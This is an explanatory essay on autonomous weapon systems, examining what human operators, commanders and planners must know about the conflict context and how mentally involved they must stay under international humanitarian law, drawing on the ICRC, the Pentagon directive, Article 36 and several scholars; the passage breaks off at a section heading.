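# What human operators of autonomous weapons must know about the armed conflict, and how far they must stay mentally involved

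## Autonomous weapons, the people who use them and the law that binds those people

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, including seabed mines that fire when a submarine passes and ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles in automatic mode. Some newer models use artificial intelligence to recognise targets, but a weapon with only a pressure fuse can also meet the definition.

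The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), contains nearly the same definition. So does *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. The ICRC states explicitly that a drone is not an autonomous weapon merely because it steers itself, and neither is a missile that locks on to a ship a person has already picked. It also excludes decision-support systems, which are software that informs or recommends targeting decisions but does not itself apply force.

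In hard cases, whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what counts as "the target". The CBU-105, an American bomb that US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, releases 40 submunitions over a group of armoured vehicles, and each one finds and strikes a vehicle by itself. The Pentagon calls such a weapon semi-autonomous because a person chose the group, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions such as the CBU-105 as autonomous weapons because a sensor, not a person, picks out each vehicle.

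Under the Pentagon's directive, the person must have chosen a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks; a model of tank is too general. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026) gives an example in which this rule is hard to apply. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear from the directive whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one. The directive's wording may change, because the president told the Pentagon to rewrite it in a memorandum of 5 June 2026, as Arms Control Today reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

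### One strike, step by step

CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the United States fielded in 1979, worked in a few simple steps. According to CNAS, a crew would anchor the mine to the ocean floor and activate it. Activation is the point after which a weapon needs no further human act to strike. An upward-looking sonar then picked up sound from the water above, and the mine's electronics compared it with the acoustic signature of a hostile submarine. Surface ships did not match, so they could pass safely. If the sound matched, the mine would release a torpedo that homed in on the submarine.

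The stored signature is an example of a target profile, the general pattern of sensor readings that triggers a strike. Other weapons measure heat, light, shape, speed, weight or electromagnetic signals, and their profiles might describe the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. Such a profile describes a kind of target rather than a particular submarine on a particular night.

Whoever activated a CAPTOR mine knew where it lay, what sort of vessel would set it off and roughly who sailed in those waters, but not which submarine would come or on what day. According to the ICRC, users of autonomous weapons in general do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, precisely when and where it will happen, or whom else it will affect. ("User" here means either the person who activates the weapon or the person who orders its use, where the difference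 does not matter.)

When a weapon moves, there is more that its operator does not know. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s flew towards the estimated position of an enemy ship. If it detected nothing there, it began a radar search of all the water the ship could have reached at full speed since launch. Every extra minute of flight enlarged that area and gave other vessels more time to enter it.

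### The weapons in use and their usual limits

Many of the autonomous weapons in service are defensive. Close-in defence guns protect ships from missiles in the last seconds of their approach, and active protection systems protect armoured vehicles from rockets and shells. Patriot and Aegis, the larger air-defence systems that the US Army and Navy introduced in the 1980s, have an automatic mode for raids that would overwhelm human operators. Crews can quickly take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

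Unlike mines, which wait for a target, loitering munitions are drones with a warhead that search or circle over an area before they strike. Only some are autonomous weapons, since a person may fly the drone and pick the target. Israel's Harpy, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radar emitters since the early 1990s, is arguably one.

The ICRC wants a new treaty but describes present practice as fairly restrained. Militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. They use most of these weapons only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and operators watch almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Landmines are the main exception. Armies used them with far fewer restrictions, and the harm to civilians led most states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

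Two American weapons show that the risk of hitting the wrong target can depend more on where a weapon is used than on how good its sensor is. CNAS judged that CAPTOR, a naval mine, posed a very low risk, partly because there were no civilian objects under the sea and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small weapon for hunting mobile missile launchers, could fly out 70 miles and search 62 square miles of land for anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders declined to field it because they worried that it might strike the wrong targets, especially as it searched a larger area or for longer.

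That caution may not last. The ICRC points to growing military interest in swarms, offensive loitering munitions and a broader range of targets. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described as an autonomous loitering munition. Just Security cites reports that it can use AI to find, select and strike targets when it has no working radio link to an operator.

### In, on and out of the loop

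Writers often classify weapons by the human's place in a "loop" of sensing, selecting and striking. A person is in the loop when the weapon carries out a step of the attack and then waits for that person to act before continuing. A person is on the loop when the weapon can complete the attack unaided while the person watches and can stop it. A person is out of the loop when nobody can watch and stop the weapon after activation. Only weapons with a person on or out of the loop meet the definition of an autonomous weapon; those with a person in the loop roughly match the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category.

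How involved an operator is depends on orders as well as hardware. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can execute a whole mission by itself. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator must still make the final decision on whether to engage a target, which in practice puts the operator in the loop. A change of orders could remove that requirement without any change to the drone.

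The US directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not specify how much is appropriate. US policy does not require a person in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treats that supposed requirement as a myth that even Pentagon officials repeat.

### Operator, commander and planner

The operator activates an autonomous weapon or watches over it while it is active. The commander decides whether to use the weapon, and where, when and against what. The planner prepares the attack by gathering information about the area, matching a weapon to the task and estimating the likely effects. In a small unit, one person may do all three jobs.

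On a warship, the captain might decide to put the defence gun into automatic mode, and a sailor at a console would then switch it over and keep watch. Both would rely on instructions and charts that staff officers prepared weeks before. The sailor may understand the gun thoroughly but know nothing about the nearby ferry route, whose timetable is known to staff officers who have never seen the console. The Pentagon defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", without specifying what that person must understand.

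Military doctrine has a related distinction between command and control, which *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes from the Australian Defence Force. A commander in that force holds responsibility, authority and accountability, and makes decisions and leads. Control is narrower and concerns carrying out orders. A soldier can therefore take a demand for human control over weapons to be only about how orders are carried out, even when the people making it also mean the commander's decisions.

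### Three rules, addressed to people

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, does not mention autonomous weapons, but its general rules on attacks apply to them. The debate over what users must know mostly concerns three of those rules.

Distinction means that an attacker may aim only at enemy fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The attacker must also spare soldiers who surrender or who are defenceless because of wounds or sickness.

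Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The test depends on what the attacker could reasonably foresee when launching the attack, regardless of the outcome.

Precautions are the practical steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. The attacker must check that the target is military, choose the weapon and method likely to do the least harm, and give warning where circumstances permit. The attacker must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. The duty extends to what is feasible, meaning what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

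The rules on conducting attacks bind people, not machines. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty on the conduct of attacks, requires several precautions of "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC says the duty falls on everyone who plans, decides upon or executes an attack, including the operator. Sensors and software may perform technical tasks such as measuring and comparing, but people must judge whether the attack is lawful and whether those tasks are performed well enough for it to be lawful, and they are accountable for both judgements.

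Once activated, an autonomous weapon can strike without further human action, so the user has to make the legal judgement before activating it. The ICRC therefore treats an attack as beginning at activation. It asks users to satisfy themselves in advance that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, allowing for changes they could reasonably foresee. Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins and whether several strikes from one weapon count as one attack or many. The answers affect how much a person must have in mind when activating the weapon.

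### Where the demand for meaningful human control came from

In 2011 Britain's Ministry of Defence published a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. The ministry wrote that letting an aircraft fire on the evidence of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". It said this would be entirely legal, provided that the controlling system could be shown to have assessed distinction, proportionality and the other legal principles appropriately. On that view, the machine makes the legal assessment and people must show that it does so properly. Ministers meanwhile promised parliament that weapons would always remain under human control.

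Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on the legal review of new weapons, thought the promise meant little as it stood. Somebody sets some parameters for even the most autonomous weapon, so requiring only "human control" excludes almost nothing. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) called for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks and set out what this required. The operator and those who plan the attack need adequate information about the target area, why a specific object has been identified as a target, the mission's objectives, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that setting. A person must start the attack by a positive act. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows.

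The phrase spread, but in 2014 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over the weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack.

Two years later, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, traced the demand to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control the attack in any substantive sense. Pressing the button would satisfy a rule that requires only a human act, so the premise about awareness sets a much higher standard.

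Roff and Moyes wrote for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose meetings in Geneva have been the main forum for discussing autonomous weapons since 2014. The convention's expert group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In November 2026 the convention's 128 member states failed to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

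The change of wording reflects two questions that Article 36's list and the example of the button had already raised. The first is what the user must know about the conflict, and about the plan that a strike serves, before activating a weapon whose exact targets nobody can yet identify. The second is how much thought and attention the user must give to the attack before activation and while the weapon is active.

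## What cognitive involvement means

In Roff and Moyes's second premise, the operator who presses the button is at the console, has the authority to shoot and causes the shot, but lacks the required state of mind, which they call "cognitive clarity or awareness". They do not define this phrase, and they leave open how far a person may be from the act, in distance or time, and still control it.

Cognitive involvement means actively thinking about an attack by attending to the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and judging whether the attack should go ahead. The UNIDIR study *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas 2022) reports a proposal that weapon interfaces should maintain the user's cognitive involvement. Several delegations to the UN talks, including Switzerland's, have taken up this proposal. Puscas applies the phrase mostly to operators who must stay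 alert while they supervise a weapon. The wider definition given here is more useful because people can also think about an attack before they activate the weapon, and an operator who is alert but judges nothing would not satisfy Roff and Moyes.

### Control, presence, attention and liability

A person who gives up physical control can become more mentally involved. Puscas recounts that operators of reconnaissance drones wanted to "fly the camera". They cared about pointing it at the right place and had little interest in steering the aircraft. Designers responded by removing direct control of roll, pitch and yaw from the interface, which left operators freer to think about what they were looking at.

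In research on automated driving, Merat and colleagues (2019) define drivers as in the loop if they physically control the car and monitor the driving situation, and on the loop if they only monitor it. Drivers who do not monitor are out of the loop, even with their hands on the wheel. Military writers instead define the terms by the person's control over the weapon. Operators are in the loop if the weapon needs their approval to attack, and on the loop if they can stop it. An operator who is watching and can abort the attack, but has lost track of the battle, is therefore on the loop in the military sense and out of the loop in Merat and colleagues' sense.

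Involvement also requires more than attention. Attention means selecting some aspects of a situation over others, and an operator can stare at a radar track for ten minutes without knowing what its colour means. Merat and colleagues count drivers as monitoring only if they also understand how the situation will develop.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that being present and having some influence are not enough. A person in the loop may be able to influence only the less morally important parts of the process, or may have too little information or too few options. Even someone whose deliberate act contributes a great deal to the outcome may be unable to respond properly in the circumstances, or may not understand what the system can really do.

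Legal responsibility and cognitive involvement can each exist without the other. Under strict liability, people may be liable for harm they caused but never thought about. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. An army can therefore name an officer as "responsible" for a weapon without making that officer think about its attacks, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming people when the proper conditions are not met may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. Responsibility can also outlast involvement, through what philosophers call tracing. Drunk drivers may be incapable of sound judgement when they crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink, knowing that they would drive.

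Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make tracing one of two conditions for meaningful human control. The other is that the system must "track" human moral reasons, meaning that its behaviour would change if the relevant reasons or facts changed. These reasons need not be the operator's and may be those of a designer or legislator. Cognitive involvement is something a particular person does, but control, on their account, belongs to an arrangement of people and machines. A weapon might therefore be under control while its operator thinks about very little.

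### Automatic and deliberative reasoning

Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, asks what kind of thinking an attack needs. Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that campaigns for limits on military robots, and wrote the guidelines for the diplomats in Geneva. He starts from a common distinction in psychology between fast, automatic reasoning, which people use for practised tasks such as riding a bicycle or playing tennis, and slow, deliberative reasoning, which they use for matters such as a diplomatic decision. Deliberative reasoning takes attention and memory, so stress or pressure to decide quickly can easily disrupt it. Automatic reasoning starts first, and a person has to override it to deliberate.

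Sharkey gives four ways in which automatic reasoning can mislead someone choosing a target. People suppress doubt, so if something in an ambiguous scene looks as if it might be a legitimate target, they feel certain that it is. They invent causes and intentions by joining fragments into a story, so someone who sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck may take the rakes for rifles. They favour belief over doubt and readily accept a target that a computer suggests, which is automation bias. And they rely on the evidence in front of them without asking what is missing. For example, they may see a man firing a rifle as hostile when a quick look around would show that he is a civilian, whom nobody may attack, protecting his goats from a wolf.

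From this Sharkey derives five conditions for a commander or operator who controls an attack:

1. The person has full awareness of the target area and its context when starting a specific attack.
2. The person can perceive and react to changes since the planning, such as a target that is no longer legitimate.
3. The person takes an active cognitive part in the attack.
4. The person has enough time to deliberate on what the targets are, whether attacking them is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental or accidental harm may follow.
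5. The person has a means of suspending or aborting the attack quickly.

Sharkey does not explain what active participation adds to awareness and time, but it makes sense as a separate condition because a person who has both may still fail to think about the attack. The standard as a whole is very high, since "full" awareness, taken literally, is more than an artillery commander has when firing over a hill. The person must also have this awareness at the start of each specific attack, so careful planning alone can never be enough. Sharkey therefore rejects any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, which is the last of his five levels of control.

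The psychology is less settled than Sharkey's short primer suggests. Devitt notes in the book chapter *Meaningful human command* (2023) that the division between automatic and deliberate thinking is controversial, since the brain may not split so neatly and the division may leave out emotion and motivation. Experienced commanders also deliberate little. Kaempf, Wolf and Miller (1993) studied 183 decisions by tactical commanders and found that the commanders made 95% of them by recognising the type of situation, with little comparison of options. In about one in eight of those cases, the commander recognised the situation by piecing together a story, which is the habit that worries Sharkey.

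That finding describes how commanders decide, not whether they decide well or lawfully. Still, a definition that admitted only slow reasoning would exclude most of what skilled commanders already do without autonomous weapons. Merat and colleagues similarly concluded that drivers can stay in the loop without effortful concentration when the scene is familiar and simple, but may need it when the scene is new or uncertain. The same approach suits weapons. A person can be cognitively involved without deliberating over every detail, but has to notice when the facts are ambiguous or strange, and then needs time to deliberate.

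### Endsley's three levels of situation awareness

Sharkey's first condition requires situation awareness, which Mica Endsley, an American researcher on how people work with complex systems, divided into three levels. People perceive the relevant things around them, understand what those things mean for their goals, and project what will happen next. Each level depends on the one before it.

Puscas illustrates the levels with a tactical commander facing enemy aircraft. Suppose the commander has to keep a bridge open for a supply convoy. At the first level, the commander sees that four enemy aircraft have entered the area, and knows their positions, type and weapons and where friendly forces are. At the second, the commander understands that aircraft of this type, in this place, threaten the bridge and therefore the convoy. At the third, the commander projects that they will attack the bridge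 from the north within minutes, and can decide whether to hold back the convoy or move the air defences. A novice might see the same aircraft but reach only the first level.

Projection matters most for the user of an autonomous weapon, because nobody can perceive a target that has not arrived. If the same commander puts an air-defence battery into automatic mode for the next two hours, some of the aircraft it might engage are still on the ground. The commander has to project what will fly through that airspace, including airliners and returning friendly aircraft.

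Cognitive involvement requires judging the attack, which even perfect situation awareness does not include. Endsley's levels describe only what a person knows. The commander could predict the whole raid correctly and never ask whether shooting the aircraft down over a town would do excessive harm to the people below.

### Content, time and bearer

Cognitive involvement has a content (what someone thinks about), a time (before or during deployment) and a bearer (the person who does the thinking). A demand for "awareness" leaves all three open, and a claim that somebody was cognitively involved in an attack conveys little until they are specified.

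Roff and Moyes want the user to understand the outcome sought, the technology and the context in which it will work. They regard technology as a tool for turning a user's intent into an outcome in a particular setting, so the user must understand all three to predict what the tool will do. The intent includes the outcomes to avoid. A person can also think hard about the wrong things. A drone operator struggling to keep the aircraft level in a high wind may not be thinking about the village underneath.

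Writers disagree most about when a person must make the decision to attack. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the debate, Roorda holds that correct planning under NATO's existing targeting procedures can preserve human control, while O'Connell and Asaro insist that an operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. Roff and Moyes say a person must start the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant. That period might be weeks for a patch of deep water but less than an hour for a street market.

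Several people can share cognitive involvement. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* finds human judgement in the work of the designers who choose training data, the commanders who limit a weapon's area and targets, and the operators who guide, observe and stop it. On this view, operators in some ways have the least control. But dividing the thinking carries a risk. On the warship near the ferry route, the staff officers and the sailor at the console know enough between them, but the ferry is safe only if somebody puts their knowledge together. Roff and Moyes consider this step, which connects the information to the weapon, the most important human act. They place it at the tactical level, the lowest level at which someone must make a legal judgement, and do not accept a general's orders as a substitute.

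### Three people who are partly involved

A supervisor can watch a screen closely without understanding it. Something like this happened in 1988 aboard the USS Vincennes, an American warship, when its crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Puscas, a complicated and badly designed display gave the controllers the false impression that the airliner was descending towards the ship. The crew also trusted the ship's Aegis combat system too much to challenge its identification of the aircraft. They were paying attention, but they misunderstood the situation and so predicted an attack that was not coming.

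That crew was cognitively involved if involvement means staying alert and engaged, as it does in most of Puscas's discussion. Merat counts people as monitoring only if they understand what they are attending to, so by that standard the crew was out of the loop. The stricter standard suits weapons better, because operators who think carefully but misunderstand the situation can still shoot down an airliner.

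Such a crew is not necessarily to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that users must check whether a system allows them to do what they ought to do, but that designers must make the check possible. Simplifying the screen may not solve the problem. Puscas reports that many engineers who study such systems believe a simpler display only hides the complexity from the user. Current practice is not a safe guide to how much understanding is enough, either. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, argues that their use has made a smaller role for operators seem appropriate, although policymakers have not explicitly endorsed that change.

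The opposite problem arises when a commander plans an attack with care, activates the weapon and goes off shift, leaving nobody to watch it. This commander paid attention, understood the situation and exercised judgment, but only beforehand. Nobody is involved during deployment, so nobody will notice if the ferry sails early.

Sharkey would say that the commander does not control the attack. So would the Geneva Academy, a Swiss centre for the study of humanitarian law and human rights. It calls for "active and constant" human control over every individual attack, exercised continuously or at least frequently and periodically. Roff and Moyes would ask whether the commander's information was still relevant and whether a person or another system could intervene in time. They would require a new order and a new legal judgement before the weapon made a second attack.

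Devitt uses a model from medicine to defend the commander. In an advance care directive, people decide while they are competent how doctors should treat them once they no longer are. In an "advance control directive", commanders would decide beforehand what an autonomous system may do, with expert advice and without time pressure. They would first rehearse in a simulation, which could slow down a cyber defence that acts too fast for anyone to follow, or speed up an undersea patrol too uneventful to hold anyone's attention. Devitt is right that a person can contribute little by watching either one in real time. But a patient's directive covers the patient's own body, while a commander's also affects civilians near a target, who have not agreed to it. Devitt also leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for the scheme to work.

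Hepworth and colleagues start from mission command, in which commanders state their intent and the risk they will accept, and trust subordinates to use their initiative. Commanders can safely go to bed because their subordinates keep thinking about the mission's purpose as events change, whereas a weapon that compares sensor readings with a target profile does not. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" to the question of whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command.

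Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that it can be permissible to deploy weapons that nobody directs or oversees at the time of attack. Wood can accept that the commander's involvement ended with the shift, because the dispute is over whether it had to continue.

An operator who approves each strike in seconds comes closest to the button-presser in Roff and Moyes's premise. A weapon that waits for approval is not an autonomous weapon, but the thinking involved is the same. This operator is present at the right moment and may fully understand the screen, but probably isn't exercising judgement. Sharkey would object that there is no time to deliberate and that a hurried operator will tend to accept whatever target the computer proposes.

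The speed of an approval does not by itself show how mentally involved the operator was. A sailor who approves fire at a missile heading for the ship has few facts to weigh and may have practised the decision many times. An operator who approves a strike on a man with a rifle has to find out why he is carrying it, since he may only be guarding against a wolf. If the operator has spent all morning studying one building, a quick approval may only confirm that nothing has changed. An operator who is given a new name every ten seconds has had no time for that kind of study.

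Some lawyers would allow the operator to rely partly on the machine. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) cites Tim McFarland of the University of Queensland as an example of this permissive view. He finds no rule of IHL that necessarily precludes "a degree of reliance on machines". An operator might then leave the measuring and matching to the software and concentrate on whether the strike is lawful, but making that judgment still takes more time than a reflexive response.

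The person at fault may also be someone other than the operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recall a philosophical example in which a captain tells a man named Jim to pick one prisoner to die, or he will have them all shot. Like the philosopher Kamm, they trace responsibility to the captain, who created the choice. By the same reasoning, when operators have no time to think, responsibility may lie with the officer who set the pace.

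## Why the user must know the conflict context

However hard a user thinks about an attack, the judgement is only as good as the facts behind it. The main argument for requiring users to know about the conflict starts from the rule of distinction and has four steps:

1. An attacker may target only military objectives and people whom the law allows attackers to target.
2. Whether a thing or a person falls into those groups often depends on facts about the conflict that sensors do not register.
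3. The law requires a person to judge whether it does.
4. A person must therefore know those facts.

Nobody in the debate disputes the first step, but critics dispute the second and third. Even if those two hold, the fourth is slightly too strong.

### What makes an object a military objective

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I defines a military objective in two parts, and an object has to meet both. First, it must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Second, destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Everything else is a civilian object. The ICRC gives examples of each kind of contribution:

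| Contribution by | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | The object is military in itself | A tank, a warship, a military radar |
| Location | The object matters because of where it is | A hill |
| Purpose | The enemy intends to use it | A bridge that enemy forces are about to cross |
| Use | The enemy is using it now | A hotel that temporarily houses troops |

A tank is a military object wherever it is, so someone who can recognise one already knows most of what matters. A hill, a bridge or a hotel is a civilian object until circumstances in the war change its status, and it can become civilian again. To classify a bridge, an attacker has to know the enemy's plans. If there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, the Protocol presumes that it is civilian.

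The second part of the definition also makes an object's status depend on the circumstances at the time. If the fighting moves away from the road below the hill, taking the hill may no longer offer any advantage, in which case the hill stops being a military objective. The ICRC therefore rejects classifying whole groups of such objects in advance, as an order to strike "all bridges" would.

### A truck, a thief and a lowered rifle

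Suppose an army requisitions a civilian truck for an hour to carry soldiers to the front. The truck is a military objective during that hour because of how it is being used, but a civilian object before and after, although its shape and engine noise hardly change. To tell which it is, an attacker has to know who has the truck at that moment and what it is carrying.

Regular armies also use civilian vehicles in large wars. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, notes that Russia and Ukraine, both short of equipment, have used them to move supplies, assault troops and the wounded. A user who knew only that the enemy drives vans would know too little, because the law protects vans carrying wounded soldiers or fleeing families.

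The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who breaks into a military base and steals weapons. If he wants to sell them for his own profit, he is a criminal and attackers may not target him. If he is taking them to the other side, he is directly participating in hostilities and loses his protection for as long as he does so. Both cases would look the same on camera. They differ in his connection to a party to the conflict, and the evidence for it might be where stolen rifles usually end up or whether an armed group has been recruiting in his town. In case of doubt, attackers must presume that he is a protected civilian.

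A soldier who lowers his rifle may be surrendering, in which case nobody may attack him, or he may be about to bring it to his shoulder and fire. The ICRC warns that the two movements could look similar in a weapon's sensor data. Even deliberate signals can be ambiguous. Belgium and France regard a white flag as surrender, whereas Canada and the United States regard it as a request to talk. An attacker needs to know what the gesture means between the two forces and what happened just before it, such as whether the soldier's unit had offered to surrender.

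A user could learn about the truck or the thief from intelligence reports before activating a weapon, if the reports are recent enough. But nobody can learn in advance, even by studying the conflict, when a particular soldier will lower his rifle to surrender. Unless a person or the weapon can recognise the surrender as it happens, the weapon must not target people.

### What the conflict context includes

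The conflict context consists of the facts about the parties, civilians, place and course of the fighting on which a target's legal status depends. For most attacks, it would include:

- the parties: which armed groups are fighting, on whose side, and whether their members wear uniforms or other distinctive signs
- the parties' habits and equipment: what they drive, whether they borrow civilian vehicles, and whether both sides use the same model of tank
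- civilian movement: market days, harvests, evacuation routes, ferry timetables, and whether civilians carry guns to protect themselves
- ceasefires and local truces: a tank is still a military objective during a truce, but firing on it may break the truce
- protected sites: where the hospitals are, and what hospitals in that region look like
- rules of engagement: the orders on when forces may fire, which are often stricter than the law

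None of this is in a target profile unless somebody puts it there, and much of it can change within days.

How much a user must know about the conflict depends on the kind of war. Wood argues that when uniformed armies are mainly trying to destroy each other's equipment, distinction is often a matter of recognising objects. In a civil war or a failed state, civilians may carry the same rifles as the fighters, so carrying one is weak evidence that someone is a fighter. Wood says that attackers there must often hold fire until a person does something hostile. A weapon that targets anyone holding a rifle might therefore be defensible on a front line that civilians have left, but plainly unlawful in a town where shopkeepers are armed.

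### Why somebody has to interpret the rules

Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, argues that a weapon cannot be programmed with all this context. Suchman, an anthropologist who had studied AI and human–machine interaction for over three decades, wrote the paper for the diplomats in Geneva.

Suchman's argument depends on the difference between a rule given to a soldier and a rule written into a program. An order to attack enemy fighters and spare civilians does not list every condition under which it applies, so the soldier has to judge whether it was meant for the situation at hand. Suchman regards this vagueness as useful, because nobody can foresee the exact conditions of combat, and the enemy works hard to defeat any assumption about how it will behave. A program's designers must specify the conditions unambiguously, but the law does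 not supply such conditions. According to Suchman, the 1949 Geneva Convention appeals to common sense, and Additional Protocol I in effect defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant.

She also borrows a distinction from David Parnas, a computer scientist who wrote about the software for America's planned missile shield in the 1980s. Simulated tests can check whether a program does exactly what its specification says, but they can never show whether it can also detect if the specification fits the conditions it meets. Similarly, a weapon might match an engine's sound to its library correctly every time, yet its target profile could still be wrong for a valley where the farmers' tractors have similar engines, and somebody who knows the valley has to notice that.

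Suchman concludes that weapons which select human targets by themselves cannot comply with the law and that states should prohibit them. She leaves aside defensive systems that respond to unambiguous signals from another machine. Part of her case is now out of date. She wrote in 2016 that AI had made no progress on situational awareness and that learning systems still depended on data in specified formats. Current models learn from open-ended text and images, without anyone having to write out a definition of a civilian for them. But even a very capable model cannot infer from a picture of a truck that a ceasefire began at noon. Someone has to supply such facts about the conflict and judge whether the model has what it needs.

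### The ICRC's limits on targets

Another response is to restrict the targets so that the user needs to know fewer facts. The ICRC wants a treaty that would allow autonomous weapons to strike only objects that are military objectives by nature, and would prohibit their use against people. It reasons that the user judges legality when activating the weapon, so the target's legal status should be unlikely to change before the weapon strikes.

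Military objectives by nature usually meet that condition and are easier to tell apart from civilian objects, as submarines were for the CAPTOR mine. But a target profile for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over would also match utility trucks used by fleeing civilians.

A person's status can change within seconds. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain or crawl towards the enemy line for treatment, and in each case he is protected. The ICRC says that if an army used weapons in swarms, or otherwise on a large scale, and they could not recognise such cases, it might violate the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC also cites landmines as a precedent, because the ban on anti-personnel mines does not cover mines aimed at vehicles.

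These limits reduce but do not eliminate what the user has to know. Some anti-tank weapons search for the sound or ground vibration of heavy vehicles, and Wood notes that they might strike construction or farming machinery by mistake. Someone who sends one over farmland has to know whether the harvest has started. In the ICRC's view, activating an autonomous weapon without knowing what else in the area could trigger it is itself an indiscriminate attack, which the law forbids.

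The limits would also have a military disadvantage. An army whose enemy travels in civilian vans could not use autonomous weapons against the vans, even on a road that no civilian had used for months. The limits are proposals that the ICRC bases on existing law, but it acknowledges that states disagree about which limits that law already contains.

### Whether outward signs are enough

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) forcefully criticizes the second step of the argument. Heller thinks opponents of autonomous weapons greatly overstate how often an attacker has to know what is in a target's mind.

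An attacker may lawfully target a soldier in enemy uniform, even one who is asleep, so the main task is to recognise the uniform. The Protocol protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". According to the ICRC's commentary, soldiers usually do this by laying down their arms and raising their hands, or by waving a white flag and emerging from shelter. A soldier who wants to surrender but does not show it remains a lawful target. For civilians who join in the fighting, the test in the ICRC's guidance is the objective purpose of the act, not the person's state of mind. Someone who delivers ammunition to the front line is a lawful target while doing so, whatever their motive.

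Heller concedes some exceptions. In one, a scenario from Human Rights Watch, a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. If the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing to clarify the situation, Heller accepts that a human soldier would be better able than an autonomous weapon to recognise that the children are playing.

Heller is largely right about intention, but the argument from distinction does not depend on it, because sensors miss other things too. Even if the thief's private motive is irrelevant, an image of a man with a crate does not show whether the objective purpose of his act is to supply one side or merely to make money. Wood shares much of Heller's view but lists several kinds of participation that are hard to detect, including serving as a lookout and calling in mortar fire on a mobile phone. The question of intention does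 not arise for the requisitioned truck, whose status depends on who is using it.

The critics have a stronger case on surrender, although according to Wood some existing autonomous platforms can already recognise gestures such as raised hands. Unconscious soldiers make no gesture, but the law protects them if the attacker should have recognised their condition. Wood answers that the law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look before firing. A pilot flying over at high speed cannot, so the law does not expect the pilot to know as much. On this view, an autonomous weapon with crude sensors is not unlawful merely because it would miss signs that an infantryman would see.

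The weakness of this answer is that the user chose the weapon. The ICRC maintains that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a remotely piloted drone could have done the same job and shown its pilot that the men in the trench were lying still, the user is not excused because the autonomous weapon could not detect this. Wood's comparison with the pilot therefore holds only where no such alternative exists.

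### Tired, frightened and biased soldiers

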